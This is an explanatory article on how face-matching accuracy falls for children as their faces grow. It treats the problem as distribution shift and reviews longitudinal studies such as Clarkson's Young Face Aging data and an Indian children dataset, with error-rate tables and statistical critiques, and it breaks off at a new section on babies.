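# Children's changing faces as a test case for distribution shift in deployed AI

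## How face matching works and why growing faces disturb it

Face recognition systems compare photographs of faces to determine whether they show the same person. Phones use them to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search collections of millions of portraits. In verification, a system checks a claimed identity by comparing a new image (the probe photo) with a stored image of the claimed person (the reference photo). In identification, it searches a collection of reference photos for the person in the probe photo.

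Developers build and calibrate most of these systems on photographs of adults. Children's faces differ from adult faces and change quickly, so a child's passport photo can go out of date within a few years. This is an example of distribution shift, the machine learning term for any difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. Such shifts are usually hard to study because nobody knows beforehand what will change or by how much. Growing faces are an unusually clear case because everybody grows, anatomists know the rough timetable, identity documents carry a date of birth, and there is a definite answer to whether two photos show the same person.

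### One comparison, step by step

A face-matching system at a border gate compares a traveller's live image with a passport photo. The software first finds the face in each image and aligns it, turning and scaling it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Bahmani and Schuckers (2022) used a typical set-up for their experiments in *Face Recognition In Children*. A detector called MTCNN located and aligned each face, a tight crop removed the background, and the software then shrank the cropped image to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. The original photos were 3,648 by 5,472 pixels.

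A neural network then turns each aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with the embedding of another face. MagFace, one of the networks in that study, produces 512 numbers. Training on large sets of photographs labelled by identity adjusts the network until embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. The network contains no record of the travellers it will later process. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes it as a general extractor of identity information from the faces of people who were usually absent from its training data. Face matching therefore works only if the features that distinguish people in the training set also distinguish new people.

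Next the software compares the two embeddings and outputs a similarity score. Research systems commonly use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Commercial products use their own scales. For one pair of photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, an algorithm from the French company Idemia gave 6803.72 and one from the American company Paravision gave 0.4118. Both scores count as strong matches.

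In the last step, the system compares the score with the threshold. If the score is at or above it, the system reports that the two photos show the same person, and otherwise that they show different people. A score below the threshold may come from an impostor, bad light, or four years of growth. The score alone doesn't indicate which, and the gate stays shut in every case.

### Two error rates and one threshold

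Two photos of the same person form a genuine pair, and two photos of different people form an impostor pair. A system can go wrong on either:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs with a score at or above the threshold, which the system wrongly accepts.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs with a score below the threshold, which the system wrongly rejects.

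Many papers report the true accept rate (TAR), which is 1 minus FNMR and means little unless the paper also reports the false match rate (FMR). Many also call FMR the false accept rate (FAR), although the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that the international standard reserves FAR for transactions in which a person may make several attempts.

Raising the threshold lowers FMR and raises FNMR. System owners usually set the threshold by choosing a tolerable FMR, sorting the scores of a large set of impostor pairs, and picking the score that only that fraction of the pairs reaches. Grother and colleagues write this as T = Q(1 − FMR), where Q is the quantile function of the impostor scores. Using this method for MagFace, Bahmani and Schuckers obtained a threshold of 0.453 for an FMR of 0.1% and 0.549 for an FMR of 0.01%.

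One reason for this procedure is that FMR is the measure of security. The owner of a border gate can state as a matter of policy how many impostors may get through, and then accept the resulting FNMR. The other reason is that impostor pairs are easier to obtain in large numbers. Ten thousand people with one photo each yield almost 50 million impostor pairs and no genuine ones. Owners need millions of pairs because their targets go down to one false match in a million, and a test with no false match among n independent pairs supports only the claim that FMR is below about 3/n. For a target of one in a million, that means at least three million pairs.

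A threshold gives the intended false match rate (FMR) only for impostor pairs like those used to set it. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which impostor pairs of the same age, sex and race had an FMR a hundred times that of random pairs. The vast majority of systems use a single fixed threshold for everyone. Grother and colleagues therefore object to the common practice in academic papers of setting a separate threshold for each group to hold FMR constant and reporting only the false non-match rate (FNMR). This hides how FMR varies between groups in a real system. The objection applies to much of the research on children.

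### How good adult matching is in 2026

Algorithms now match adult faces extremely well. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on 26 June, Grother (2026), who works on NIST's face recognition tests, described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a collection of 12 million other people. He then ran searches with ten algorithms, using photos of himself from 2003 to 2021, one of them in full profile, and the portrait came up first with a high score. The demonstration involved only one volunteer, but large tests also show high accuracy. In 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, Idemia's algorithm matched 99.88% of faces correctly in a test on 12 million mugshots. Newer algorithms also easily matched the Lennon photos on which two algorithms from 2014 had failed.

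Grother said that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" under certain conditions. The algorithm must be recent and among the leading ones, the person must be in the collection, nobody may have manipulated the image, and the image must fall within what he called the capture envelope, a range of acceptable qualities such as pose, lighting and resolution. These conditions form an operating range, meaning the stated conditions within which testers have shown a system to work. The reference photo must also be no more than X years old. Grother didn't give a value for X, and a single value would be hard to defend because the right one depends so much on the age of the person in the photo.

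The same talk listed the remaining causes of error as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children, and injury. The first three were already on NIST's list in 2025. Grother illustrated the ageing problem with border photographs, using 1.6 million reference photos and 3.8 million searches balanced by sex, age group and the time between the reference and probe photos. An algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men whose reference photo had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Accuracy was best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Grother added that some algorithms do much better, so these figures are better evidence of how hard the task is than of the best accuracy achievable.

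### How a face grows

At birth the braincase is much closer to its adult size than the face is. By the age of six the braincase has reached about 94% of its adult size, while the middle of the face and the lower jaw are still well behind, according to *Conceptual growth curves of oropharyngeal soft tissues and craniofacial skeletal structures* (Yoon, Hor and Kim, 2026). This difference gives young children their familiar look. *Age Changes of Jaws and Soft Tissue Profile* (Sharma, Arora and Valiathan, 2014) describes a high, upright forehead above a short, wide, flat face, with wide-set eyes, a small nose with a low bridge, and a receding chin.

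The rest of the face catches up over the years to about 18. The lower jaw grows more and for longer than the upper jaw, which brings the chin forward. The nose lengthens by a little over a millimetre each year, and its bridge changes from concave to convex. The forehead begins to slope as the air spaces behind the brow expand, and the lips become longer and thicker. *Updating Standards of Facial Growth in Romanian Children and Adolescents* reports that face height increases faster than face width, and that the distance between the inner corners of the eyes changes little. When the software aligns faces, it scales each one to the same standard positions, which cancels growth in overall size but leaves the change in proportions.

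The pace of facial growth also varies with age. Between 18 months and two years the surface of the face moves outwards by an average of 1.50 mm in half a year, and between four and five years by only 0.54 mm, according to *A semi-automatic three-dimensional technique using a regionalized facial template*. Growth later speeds up again. *Facial growth and development trajectories based on three-dimensional images* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3D images of 2,112 people of European ancestry aged 3 to 40. In its model, facial size grew fastest at about ten in both sexes and levelled off after 18. The rate of shape change fell steadily with age in girls, but boys had a marked spurt between 12 and 15, mostly around the nose. A three-year gap therefore means a different amount of change at two, seven and thirteen, and at thirteen the amount also depends on sex.

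Adults' faces change more slowly than children's, and mostly in different ways. The first signs of ageing appear between 20 and 30, and *Facial aging trajectories* attributes adult ageing to gravity, loss of volume, less elastic tissue, the redistribution of fat and a gradual loss of bone. Bahmani and Schuckers contrast changes in soft tissue in adults with changes in bone in children. This is roughly right, although Sharma and colleagues cite follow-up work on people aged 17 to 83 whose facial skeletons never quite stopped changing. The difference in speed is clearer. Similarity scores for genuine pairs fell by about 0.03 a year in the children Bahmani and Schuckers followed, and by about 0.01 or less in most of their adult comparisons.

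### Being young and having grown

Two different things can go wrong with a child's photo, and discussions of "face recognition in children" often run them together.

Face matching can fail because a person is young or because they have grown since their reference photo was taken. If a six-year-old is photographed twice in one week, the child has not grown between the photos, so any trouble comes from the face being unlike the adult faces on which the developers trained the network and set the threshold. Growth causes the trouble when a woman of 20 is matched against a reference photo from age 12. Her probe photo shows an ordinary adult face, well inside the training data, but that face no longer resembles the one in the reference photo.

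Being young mainly disturbs the impostor pairs, which compare two different people. Grother and colleagues found more false matches among children than among middle-aged adults, with the largest effect in the youngest. Apple puts the false match rate of Face ID, its system for unlocking phones, at about one in a million, but warns that the probability is higher for children under 13 because "their distinct facial features might not have fully developed". Anatomy gives that explanation some support, since children's faces vary less in shape than young adults' faces. Zhong and colleagues multiplied the variances along five main directions of face shape, and the product at ages 6 to 9 was 36.5% of the product at 18 to 20 among girls and 29.8% among boys. That corresponds to an average shortfall of only about a fifth in each direction.

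A second explanation is that the network may place all children close together in the embedding space if training never required it to tell them apart. Grother's 2026 talk described a similar problem with image quality, in which different people could receive high similarity scores when their face images were 32 by 24 pixels, far smaller than the software was designed for. An unfamiliar input therefore does not reliably produce a low score and a safe rejection. Grother and colleagues measured the effect without looking for its cause, so their work leaves open which explanation matters more for children.

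A child's growth between photos makes genuine pairs harder to match, because only those pairs show the same person twice. A newer reference photo deals directly with this problem, while adding children to the training set may help with the separate problem of recognizing children's faces in general.

Separating the effects of youth and growth in data takes some care. Ngan and Grother (2014), in *Automated Facial Age Estimation*, reported accuracy on visa photographs by age group and found younger people harder to recognise. They reported that older people are easier both to recognise as themselves and to distinguish from others. But the time gaps in their data also differed, averaging 3.9 years for those aged 9 to 13 and about two years for adults, so a table by age alone would have attributed some of the effect of growth to youth. Ngan and Grother therefore treated accuracy as a function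 of both age and ageing. They rejected the simplest model, in which accuracy falls in a straight line with the time gap, because "five years at 30 is not five years at 40", an objection that applies even more strongly to children.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a modest change in scores can affect error rates. Suppose scores follow bell curves, and impostor pairs among adults have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The owner wants an FMR of 0.1%. On a bell curve, one value in a thousand lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 0.309.

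Similarity scores for genuine adult pairs have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The threshold is (0.70 − 0.309) / 0.12 = 3.26 standard deviations below that mean, so the system wrongly rejects about 0.06% of genuine pairs, or about one honest adult in 1,800.

If growth lowers the genuine mean to 0.45, which would take about eight years at the loss of 0.03 a year mentioned above, the threshold is only 1.18 standard deviations below the mean and FNMR is about 12%. The mean has dropped by roughly a third, but the number of wrongly rejected people has risen about two-hundredfold. Separately from growth, being young can raise FMR. If impostor pairs of children have a mean of 0.08 instead of 0, the threshold is 2.29 standard deviations above it and FMR is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate the owner asked for.

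| Pairs | Impostor mean | Genuine mean | Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0 | 0.70 | 0.309 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Young, no growth between photos | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.309 | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| Young, and grown since the reference photo | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.309 | 1.1% | 12% |
| The same children, stricter threshold | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.389 | 0.1% | 31% |

Moving the threshold is a poor repair because the genuine and impostor curves now overlap, and no threshold can separate them. In the last row, a threshold of 0.389 restores the intended FMR for children, but the system then rejects almost a third of the genuine pairs. Lowering the threshold to bring FNMR back to 0.06% would be worse, because it would have to drop to about 0.06, and more than half of all impostor pairs would then pass.

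The jumps are sharp because a threshold for a very low FMR sits far out in the tail of the impostor curve, where a small shift in the curve multiplies the area beyond the threshold. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, especially in the tails, so the example illustrates the mechanism but should not be used as a forecast.

### Which kind of distribution shift this is

A standard vocabulary exists for describing how new data can differ from old. Write x for the input and y for the label. In face matching x is a pair of photos, and y is either "same person" or "different people". P(x) describes how often each kind of pair turns up, P(y) gives the shares of genuine and impostor pairs, and P(y given x) is the probability that a particular pair shows the same person. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

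P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out three types of shift, each of which changes one factor and holds another fixed.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) |
| Label shift (or prior probability shift) | P(y) | P(x given y) |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) |

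Label shift, here a change in the proportions of genuine and impostor pairs, does occur in face matching. Grother and colleagues note that impostors almost never make an attempt in some access-control systems but are a real concern elsewhere. However, label shift cannot explain why children's growth disturbs matching. FMR is calculated only from impostor pairs and FNMR only from genuine ones, so a change in their proportions changes neither rate. Growth alters what a genuine pair looks like, which is a change in P(x given y).

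The problem looks like covariate shift. Pairs of children's photos, and pairs with years of growth between the photos, are rare in the training data but common in use, so P(x) has changed. P(y given x) has arguably stayed the same, because people keep their identity as they grow up and the correct answer for a given pair of photos doesn't depend on who asks. On this view, the network has learned a constant rule well for adults and badly for children.

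The gate, however, uses only the score, and the relation between score and label does change as children grow. In the invented curves, with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, a pair with a score of 0.30 has about a 22% probability of showing the same person among adults, and about an 81% probability among children who have grown. This is concept shift, accompanied by a change in how often each score occurs. The threshold of 0.309 rejects the pair in both groups, which is usually right for adults but usually wrong for these children.

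So the classification depends on what counts as the input. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes shifts in which the joint distribution of the label and a few chosen features changes, while the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. Age and time gap are good candidates for the chosen features. Genuine pairs of seven-year-olds with a three-year gap should look much the same in one country's passport system as in another's if the cameras and populations are similar. A tester who measures both error rates for every combination of age and time gap could then estimate the error rates for a new mix of travellers.

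That works only for combinations that somebody has tested. If the data contain no photo of a child at three paired with one of the same child at eleven, they supply no value of P(y given x) for such a pair. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) states formally that the usual measures of a change in P(y given x) are ill-defined wherever the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. It proposes a measure based on optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. The method pairs new inputs with old ones, and the measure then compares their labels. A successor, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), extends the definition and shows how it relates to earlier definitions. This makes the shift measurable in principle, but the measurement still requires labels,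 which for growing faces must come from photographs of the same children taken years apart.

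## Schoolchildren photographed again and again as they grew

Since 2016, researchers at Clarkson University in New York State have visited local schools every six months to photograph the same children. Their Young Face Aging (YFA) database supports longitudinal research, which measures the same people repeatedly over time. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) is the fullest analysis of the database and covers 3,831 photos of 330 children aged 3 to 18. The longest gaps between photos of the same child are close to eight years.

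### Eight years of school photographs

The team kept the conditions for the photos as constant as it could. It used a high-resolution camera under classroom lighting, asked for a neutral expression, took at least two photos of each child per visit, and threw out very blurry images and awkward poses. Some variation remained, including glasses, caps and changes in the light. Most of the children are white. Some ages are approximate because the team inferred them from school grade when families declined to give a birth date.

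Singh and colleagues matched the photos with MagFace. Any photo could serve as a reference, with every later photo of the same child used as a probe. They chose one threshold, 0.45, which gave a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% over the whole database, and applied it to every age and time gap. The table gives the true accept rate (TAR), with the number of children behind each figure in brackets.

| Age in reference photo | Gap 0.5–2 years | Gap 2.5–4 years | Gap 4.5–6 years | Gap 6.5–8 years |
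|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 97.8% (88) | 96.3% (65) | 86.7% (55) | 63.1% (20) |
| 5.5–7 | 97.9% (133) | 95.2% (82) | 85.9% (63) | 80.2% (43) |
| 7.5–9 | 98.3% (161) | 95.7% (99) | 85.7% (88) | 65.6% (51) |
| 9.5–11 | 98.9% (141) | 95.4% (112) | 88.7% (89) | 75.5% (39) |
| 11.5–13 | 99.7% (114) | 95.8% (65) | 89.2% (41) | 72.2% (4) |
| Average of the rows | 98.5% | 95.7% | 87.2% | 71.3% |
| Different children | 323 | 199 | 146 | 126 |

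The counts in the last row come from *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition*, a 2025 presentation at NIST by Singh and Schuckers. These counts are smaller than the column totals because one child can supply reference photos at several ages.

The system wrongly rejected about 1.5% of genuine pairs within two years of the reference photo, and almost 29% after six and a half years or more. With each step to a longer gap, the rate rose by 2.8 percentage points, then 8.4, then 15.9. This can happen even if faces don't change faster in later years. If scores fall at a steady rate, few genuine pairs drop below the threshold at first, but many do once the bulk of the genuine scores gets close to it.

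Tightening the threshold to 0.56 cuts FMR to 0.01%, but it also lowers TAR over all ages and gaps from 95.5% to 82.3%, so the system rejects about four times as many genuine pairs.

Age at the time of the reference photo made much less difference than the gap. Within two years, even the 3- to 5-year-olds matched 97.8% of the time. (Infants and toddlers are much harder. The best TAR at any later session in *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) was 47.55%.)

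The decline along each row of the table is more likely to come from the years of growth since the reference photo than from older faces being harder to match. The time gap and the age in the probe photo rise together along a row, because the probe age is the reference age plus the gap. But MagFace matches faces of about 11 well when the gap is short: 98.9% of pairs matched when the reference photo showed a child of 9.5 to 11 and the gap was at most two years. In the top right cell, where many of the children were also about 11 in their probe photos, 63.1% of pairs matched.

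Singh and colleagues break down only TAR by age. The FMR of 0.1% is an average over impostor pairs of all ages, so their table doesn't show whether the youngest children were also the easiest to mistake for one another.

Hossain and Schuckers (2026), in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, found a similar pattern in a smaller test of MagFace on a fifth of the YFA children, who were kept out of training. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are equal, rose from 1.18% at six months to 2.49% at three years. Fine-tuning on child faces lowered it.

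### The same networks on children and adults

In an earlier analysis of the database, Bahmani and Schuckers (2022) compared children with adults. They had only three years of data, from 231 children, but they ran several networks on both the children's photos and existing collections of adult photos. The most comparable adult collection, MORPH-II, also used controlled photography and includes people aged 16 to 77, photographed up to five years apart.

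| Network | Children's TAR at 6 months | Children's TAR at 3 years | Score lost per year, children | Score lost per year, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 98.2% | 94.9% | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| ArcFace-Focal | 97.6% | 91.6% | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Facenet-V1 | 95.8% | 76.0% | 0.028 | 0.008 |

*TAR at an FMR of 0.1%. Yearly losses are in each network's own similarity scores.*

With all three networks, children's scores fell at least three times as fast as adults'. The adult and child photos differ in camera, setting and ethnicity as well as age, so comparing their accuracy directly is risky. The yearly drop in score is safer to compare because it mostly reflects change within the same person.

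The choice of network also mattered more for children. At an FMR of 0.01%, ArcFace-Focal was the best network on the MORPH-II adults, with a TAR of 98.9% against 96.8% for MagFace. On the children, MagFace was best with 93.3%, while ArcFace-Focal had a TAR of 85.4%, rejecting more than twice as many genuine pairs. A buyer relying on the adult results would therefore have chosen the wrong network for a school or a family border lane.

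The same thing can happen earlier, when software finds and crops the face in a photo. Singh and Schuckers compared tools for this step. MTCNN and RetinaFace gave the best accuracy on children, while OpenCV did well on adults but less well on children. They also found that noses and other features grew markedly relative to the distance between the eyes from ages 4 to 16.

Bahmani and Schuckers concluded that matching children's faces may be feasible over gaps of up to three years, the longest in their data. The later table supports that conclusion, since the serious losses begin after about four years.

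### An earlier study of 919 Indian children

Deb, Nain and Jain (2017) followed a larger group of children in *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition*, before the Clarkson project had produced results on faces. They wanted to know whether face recognition could trace missing and trafficked children, for whom a family photo is often the only record. Their Children Longitudinal Face (CLF) dataset holds 3,682 photos of 919 children aged 2 to 18, with about four photos per child spanning an average of 4.2 years. The images were small, at 354 by 472 pixels, and many showed turned heads, scarves, bandages or sunglasses.

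The researchers tested a commercial matcher and FaceNet, an open-source network they had fine-tuned on other children's faces. They then added the two systems' scores together.

| Matcher | 1 year, FMR 0.1% | 3 years, FMR 0.1% | 1 year, FMR 0.01% | 3 years, FMR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 81.9% | 49.3% | 64.5% | 38.2% |
| FaceNet | 83.8% | 59.8% | 67.9% | 34.8% |
| Combined | 90.2% | 73.3% | 80.6% | 53.3% |

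These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Bahmani and Schuckers ran a FaceNet model on the Clarkson photos and got a true accept rate (TAR) of 80.1% after one year and 43.4% after three, both at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%. Both TARs are higher than in India, probably in part because the photos were better, but the fall is just as steep.

Newer matchers do far better on Indian children too. Singh and colleagues cite a later study of 7,473 Indian children in which ArcFace reached a TAR of 98.32% and a commercial matcher 98.99% on photos taken six years apart, at an FMR of 0.1%. Both are well above MagFace's 87.2% for Clarkson children with gaps of 4.5 to 6 years. The difference is puzzling because MagFace beats ArcFace on the Clarkson photos. Singh and colleagues suggest that ethnicity or the mix of ages may explain it. The size of the decline depends heavily on the matcher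 and the children, so the 87.2% figure does not apply to children in general.

### A model of each child's decline

Averages at one year and at three years can mislead if they come from different groups of children. Deb and colleagues therefore also fitted a multilevel model, which estimates a line for each child and an overall line for the population at the same time.

They began by comparing each child's first photo with all of that child's later ones, which gave 2,763 scores. They standardised these by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a change of 1 means one standard deviation of the genuine scores. The first level of the model describes what happens within one child:

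Yᵢⱼ = π₀ᵢ + π₁ᵢ · Tᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is the score of child i's jth photo, and Tᵢⱼ is the number of years since the first photo. The child's line starts at π₀ᵢ and changes by π₁ᵢ each year. εᵢⱼ is the difference between the photo's score and the line, which may reflect a smile, a shadow or a scarf.

The second level describes how children differ from one another:

π₀ᵢ = γ₀₀ + b₀ᵢ  and  π₁ᵢ = γ₁₀ + b₁ᵢ

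The two γ terms are the average starting point and the average yearly change. The b terms are one child's departures from those averages. Putting the levels together gives

Yᵢⱼ = (γ₀₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (γ₁₀ + b₁ᵢ) · Tᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

For the combined matcher, γ₁₀ was −0.2444, so the average child's score fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation a year, or one standard deviation in 4.1 years. A table of averages would not show an individual child's score crossing the average. For example, a child with b₀ = 0.5 and b₁ = −0.1 starts half a standard deviation above average but loses 0.34 standard deviations a year, and falls below the average child's score after five years.

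The model estimates how widely the b terms vary between children and how widely single photos scatter around each child's line, instead of estimating each child's b as a free parameter. This allows a child with two photos to contribute alongside one with six. The model's main weakness here is its straight line, which averages over children's growth spurts.

Deb and colleagues added sex to the model and found that boys' scores fell significantly faster than girls'. They suggest facial hair and later maturity as reasons. Bahmani and Schuckers found no effect of sex, but the children they studied were at most 14, so many of the boys had not finished the growth spurt of early adolescence. In the longer Clarkson data, TAR is only slightly higher for girls (95.8%) than for boys (94.9%).

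### Adults over ten years

The adult benchmark comes from *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging* (Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017), which applied the same approach to 147,784 police mugshots of 18,007 repeat offenders in Florida and a second set of 9,572 people from Michigan. All were at least 18. Deb and colleagues estimated that, with the better of two commercial matchers, 99% of people would still score above the threshold for a 0.01% FMR 10.5 years after their first photo. For the other matcher, the estimate was 8.5 years.

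These figures describe people's trend lines, and a single photo can score below its owner's line. For the Florida data, the study reports a variance of 0.247 between people's starting points, 0.0036 between their yearly slopes, and 0.295 between single photos and their lines. If scores are normally distributed, these variances imply that about 98% of individual comparisons would still pass at 10.5 years. The weaker matcher's figure of 8.5 years depends more on an assumption, because it applies to photos of average quality. Without the adjustment for quality, it was 5.5 years.

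Adult scores fell by 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.22 to 0.24 for the Indian children. The ratio of about two is rough because the photos and some of the matchers differed, but it is in the same direction as the threefold difference Bahmani and Schuckers found using the same networks on both groups.

According to one sentence in the Indian study, 99% of the children stayed above the threshold for two to two and a half years at an FMR of 0.01%, which would put them almost on a par with adults over short periods. This must be a mistake, because the band in the corresponding graph covers 80% of the children, and in the study's own table the combined matcher accepts only 80.6% of genuine pairs after one year.

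### Why searches seemed to survive seven years

Deb and colleagues also tested identification. They put the first photos of all 919 children into a collection and searched it with the later photos, along with photos of 756 children who were not in it. A search succeeded if the right child came first with a score above the threshold. The combined matcher succeeded in 77.9% of searches after one year and 75.4% after seven, whereas verification accuracy had fallen by 17 percentage points between the first year and the third. Based on the search results, Deb and colleagues called it feasible to identify missing children after seven years.

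The threshold cannot easily explain the difference. The searches used a false accept rate of 1%, but the study does not specify whether that means 1% of searches or 1% of comparisons. If it means searches, the rate per comparison is about 1% divided by 919, or roughly 0.001%. That is much stricter than in the verification test, and growth does more damage at strict thresholds: at an FMR of 0.01%, verification lost 27 points between the first and third years. If it means comparisons, about nine wrong children would pass the threshold in a typical search, and the main difficulty would be for the right child to outscore the 918 others. That is roughly as hard as passing a threshold with an FMR of one in 918, or about 0.1%, so success should have fallen much as verification did.

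As another check, the multilevel model's loss of 0.2444 standard deviations a year would add up to 1.47 over six more years. On a bell curve with a fixed threshold, that would lower a success rate of 77.9% to about 24%.

Ranking may have helped somewhat. The collection held only each child's first photo, so a teenager's probe photo was compared mostly with photos of younger children, who probably look less like the teenager than classmates would. The scores for the wrong children may therefore have dropped along with the score for the right one. This would keep the right child in first place but would not lift that child's score over a threshold.

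That leaves the make-up of the groups, which seems the most likely explanation. The average child's photos spanned 4.2 years, so only a minority can have had photos seven years apart, and the study doesn't give their number. If there were 50 such children and each one's searches succeeded or failed together, the 75.4% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 87%, easily wide enough to include a real fall of 14 points. These children may also have had better photos from the start. Their age would, if anything, have made them harder to recognize, since a child with photos seven years apart before 18 was at most 11 in the first one.

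Comparing the one-year and seven-year searches of the same children would largely settle whether a photo taken seven years earlier can be used to find a missing child. Until someone does, the search result is weak evidence that it can.

### How much 20 children can show

The number of children matters just as much in the Clarkson table. Singh and colleagues give each TAR a 95% interval. The interval for the youngest group at the longest gap is 60.2% to 66.1%, which is narrow for 20 children. The interval for the cell with four children is slightly narrower, at 69.4% to 75.1%.

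They obtained the intervals by bootstrapping, which imitates collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. Bootstrapping by comparison means drawing comparisons at random, putting each one back before the next draw, calculating TAR from the sample, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting TAR values form the interval. Bootstrapping by child means drawing children instead, and including all of a child's comparisons each time that child is drawn.

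The difference matters because one child's comparisons tend to succeed or fail together. They often share a reference photo, and if a girl's jaw has changed a great deal since she was four, it has changed in every recent photo of her. If ten of her comparisons fail, resampling single comparisons treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence, while resampling by child treats them as evidence about one child who has become hard to match. Deb and colleagues resampled by child, drawing 919 children with replacement 1,000 times and refitting their model each time.

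Singh and colleagues do not name the unit they drew, but the widths of the intervals strongly suggest it was the individual comparison. With 1,000 independent comparisons and a TAR of 63.1%, the standard error is √(0.631 × 0.369 / 1,000), or 1.5 points, which gives an interval of 60.1% to 66.1%, almost identical to the published one. The same calculation reproduces the limits of all 20 intervals in the table to within about 0.3 points, whether the cell holds 161 children or four, so the intervals do not reflect the number of children.

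At the other extreme, suppose that each child's comparisons all succeed or all fail. The 20 children then amount to 20 observations. The standard error becomes √(0.631 × 0.369 / 20), or 10.8 percentage points, and the interval is roughly 42% to 84%.

The effective number of independent comparisons lies between the number of children and the total number of comparisons, depending on how strongly results correlate within a child. With m comparisons for each of n children and a correlation of ρ, this number is nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The next table assumes 20 comparisons per child.

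| Correlation within a child | Effective number of comparisons | 95% interval around 63.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 58% to 68% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 53% to 73% |
| 0.65 | 30 | 46% to 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 42% to 84% |

The value of 0.65 comes from *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers, 2025), the same laboratory's study of iris scans from 276 children. It is only a rough guide for faces because it describes iris match scores, and accept-or-reject decisions usually correlate less than scores do. But failures in that study also clustered strongly, with every wrongly rejected pair coming from 26 of the children.

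*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) gives a formula for the variance of the estimated false non-match rate (FNMR). If everyone contributes the same number of photos, this variance equals the variance of individual people's rejection rates divided by the number of people. Extra photos of the same child make the estimate of that child's rate more precise, but they cannot replace photos of more children.

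Fogliato and colleagues found that resampling by person gives intervals for FMR that are too narrow, because each impostor pair involves two people. Bootstrap intervals for FNMR are also too narrow when errors are very rare, and they have zero width when the sample contains no errors. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula that remains reliable for rates near 0% and 100%, with its variance adjusted for the dependence between comparisons. In the extreme case where each child counts as one observation, the Wilson interval is about 42% to 80% for the 20 children and 28% to 95% for the four.

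Wider intervals undermine one of the study's findings but not its main one. Singh and colleagues point to the uneven results at the longest gap, where TAR goes from 63% to 80% to 66% as age rises, as a sign of complex effects of age. If each child counts once, a chi-square test of whether the five groups differ gives about 3.5, and chance alone would give 4 on average, so the variation needs no anatomical explanation. The overall decline as the gap lengthens is much firmer. Even on the same extreme assumption, the 126 children at the longest gap give an interval of about 63% to 79%, far below the 98.5% for gaps of up to two years.

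### Children who leave and children who join late

The number of children in the Clarkson table falls from 323 to 126 as the gap grows. Some had left the study, and others had joined too recently to have old photos, since the team recruits new 3- to 5-year-olds every year. In the 2022 data, 135 of the 231 children had reached the three-year gap.

The laboratory's iris project gives an idea of how many children leave such studies. It ran in schools in Potsdam, New York, over the same years, though it is unclear whether the same children took part in both. About 86% returned from one session to the next. The pandemic forced a long break, and 60% of all children ever enrolled took part in the final session.

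If children leave for reasons unrelated to their faces or photos, such as a parent's new job, the only effect is a smaller sample. The results become biased when the children who leave would have matched better or worse than those who stay. Suppose that 80 of 100 children photograph well and have a TAR of 80% after seven years, while the other 20 fidget and have a TAR of 40%. The TAR for the whole group is 72%. If half of the fidgety children drop out, the measured TAR will be almost 76%.

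Some datasets select people this way from the start. The adult mugshot study included only people with at least four or five photos spread over five years or more, so it could not measure how well the matchers would have done on everyone else. A multilevel model reduces the problem, because a child who leaves after three years still contributes three years of scores to the estimate of decline. The problem remains if children leave for reasons that their earlier scores and other recorded facts don't capture.

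Late joining also causes a problem at the longest gaps. The photos run from 2016 to November 2023, so every pair with a gap of at least six and a half years has a reference photo from before the middle of 2017. If the team was still learning how to light or pose the children in its first few sessions, the full effect would show up at the longest gap. The cell with four children also has no seven- or eight-year gaps, because a child of 11.5 reaches 18, the oldest age in the database, after six and a half years.

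Singh and Schuckers report that the team has photographed 60 of the children over the full eight years, in 1,322 images. Limiting the table to those 60 would compare the same children at every gap. With each child counted once, a TAR of 71% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, still small enough to confirm a fall from 98%.

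## Babies and toddlers

The Clarkson schoolchildren were at least three years old in their first photos. Younger children's faces change faster, and babies will not hold a pose for a camera. Yet much of the demand for recognising children is for those under three.

### Who wants to recognise a baby

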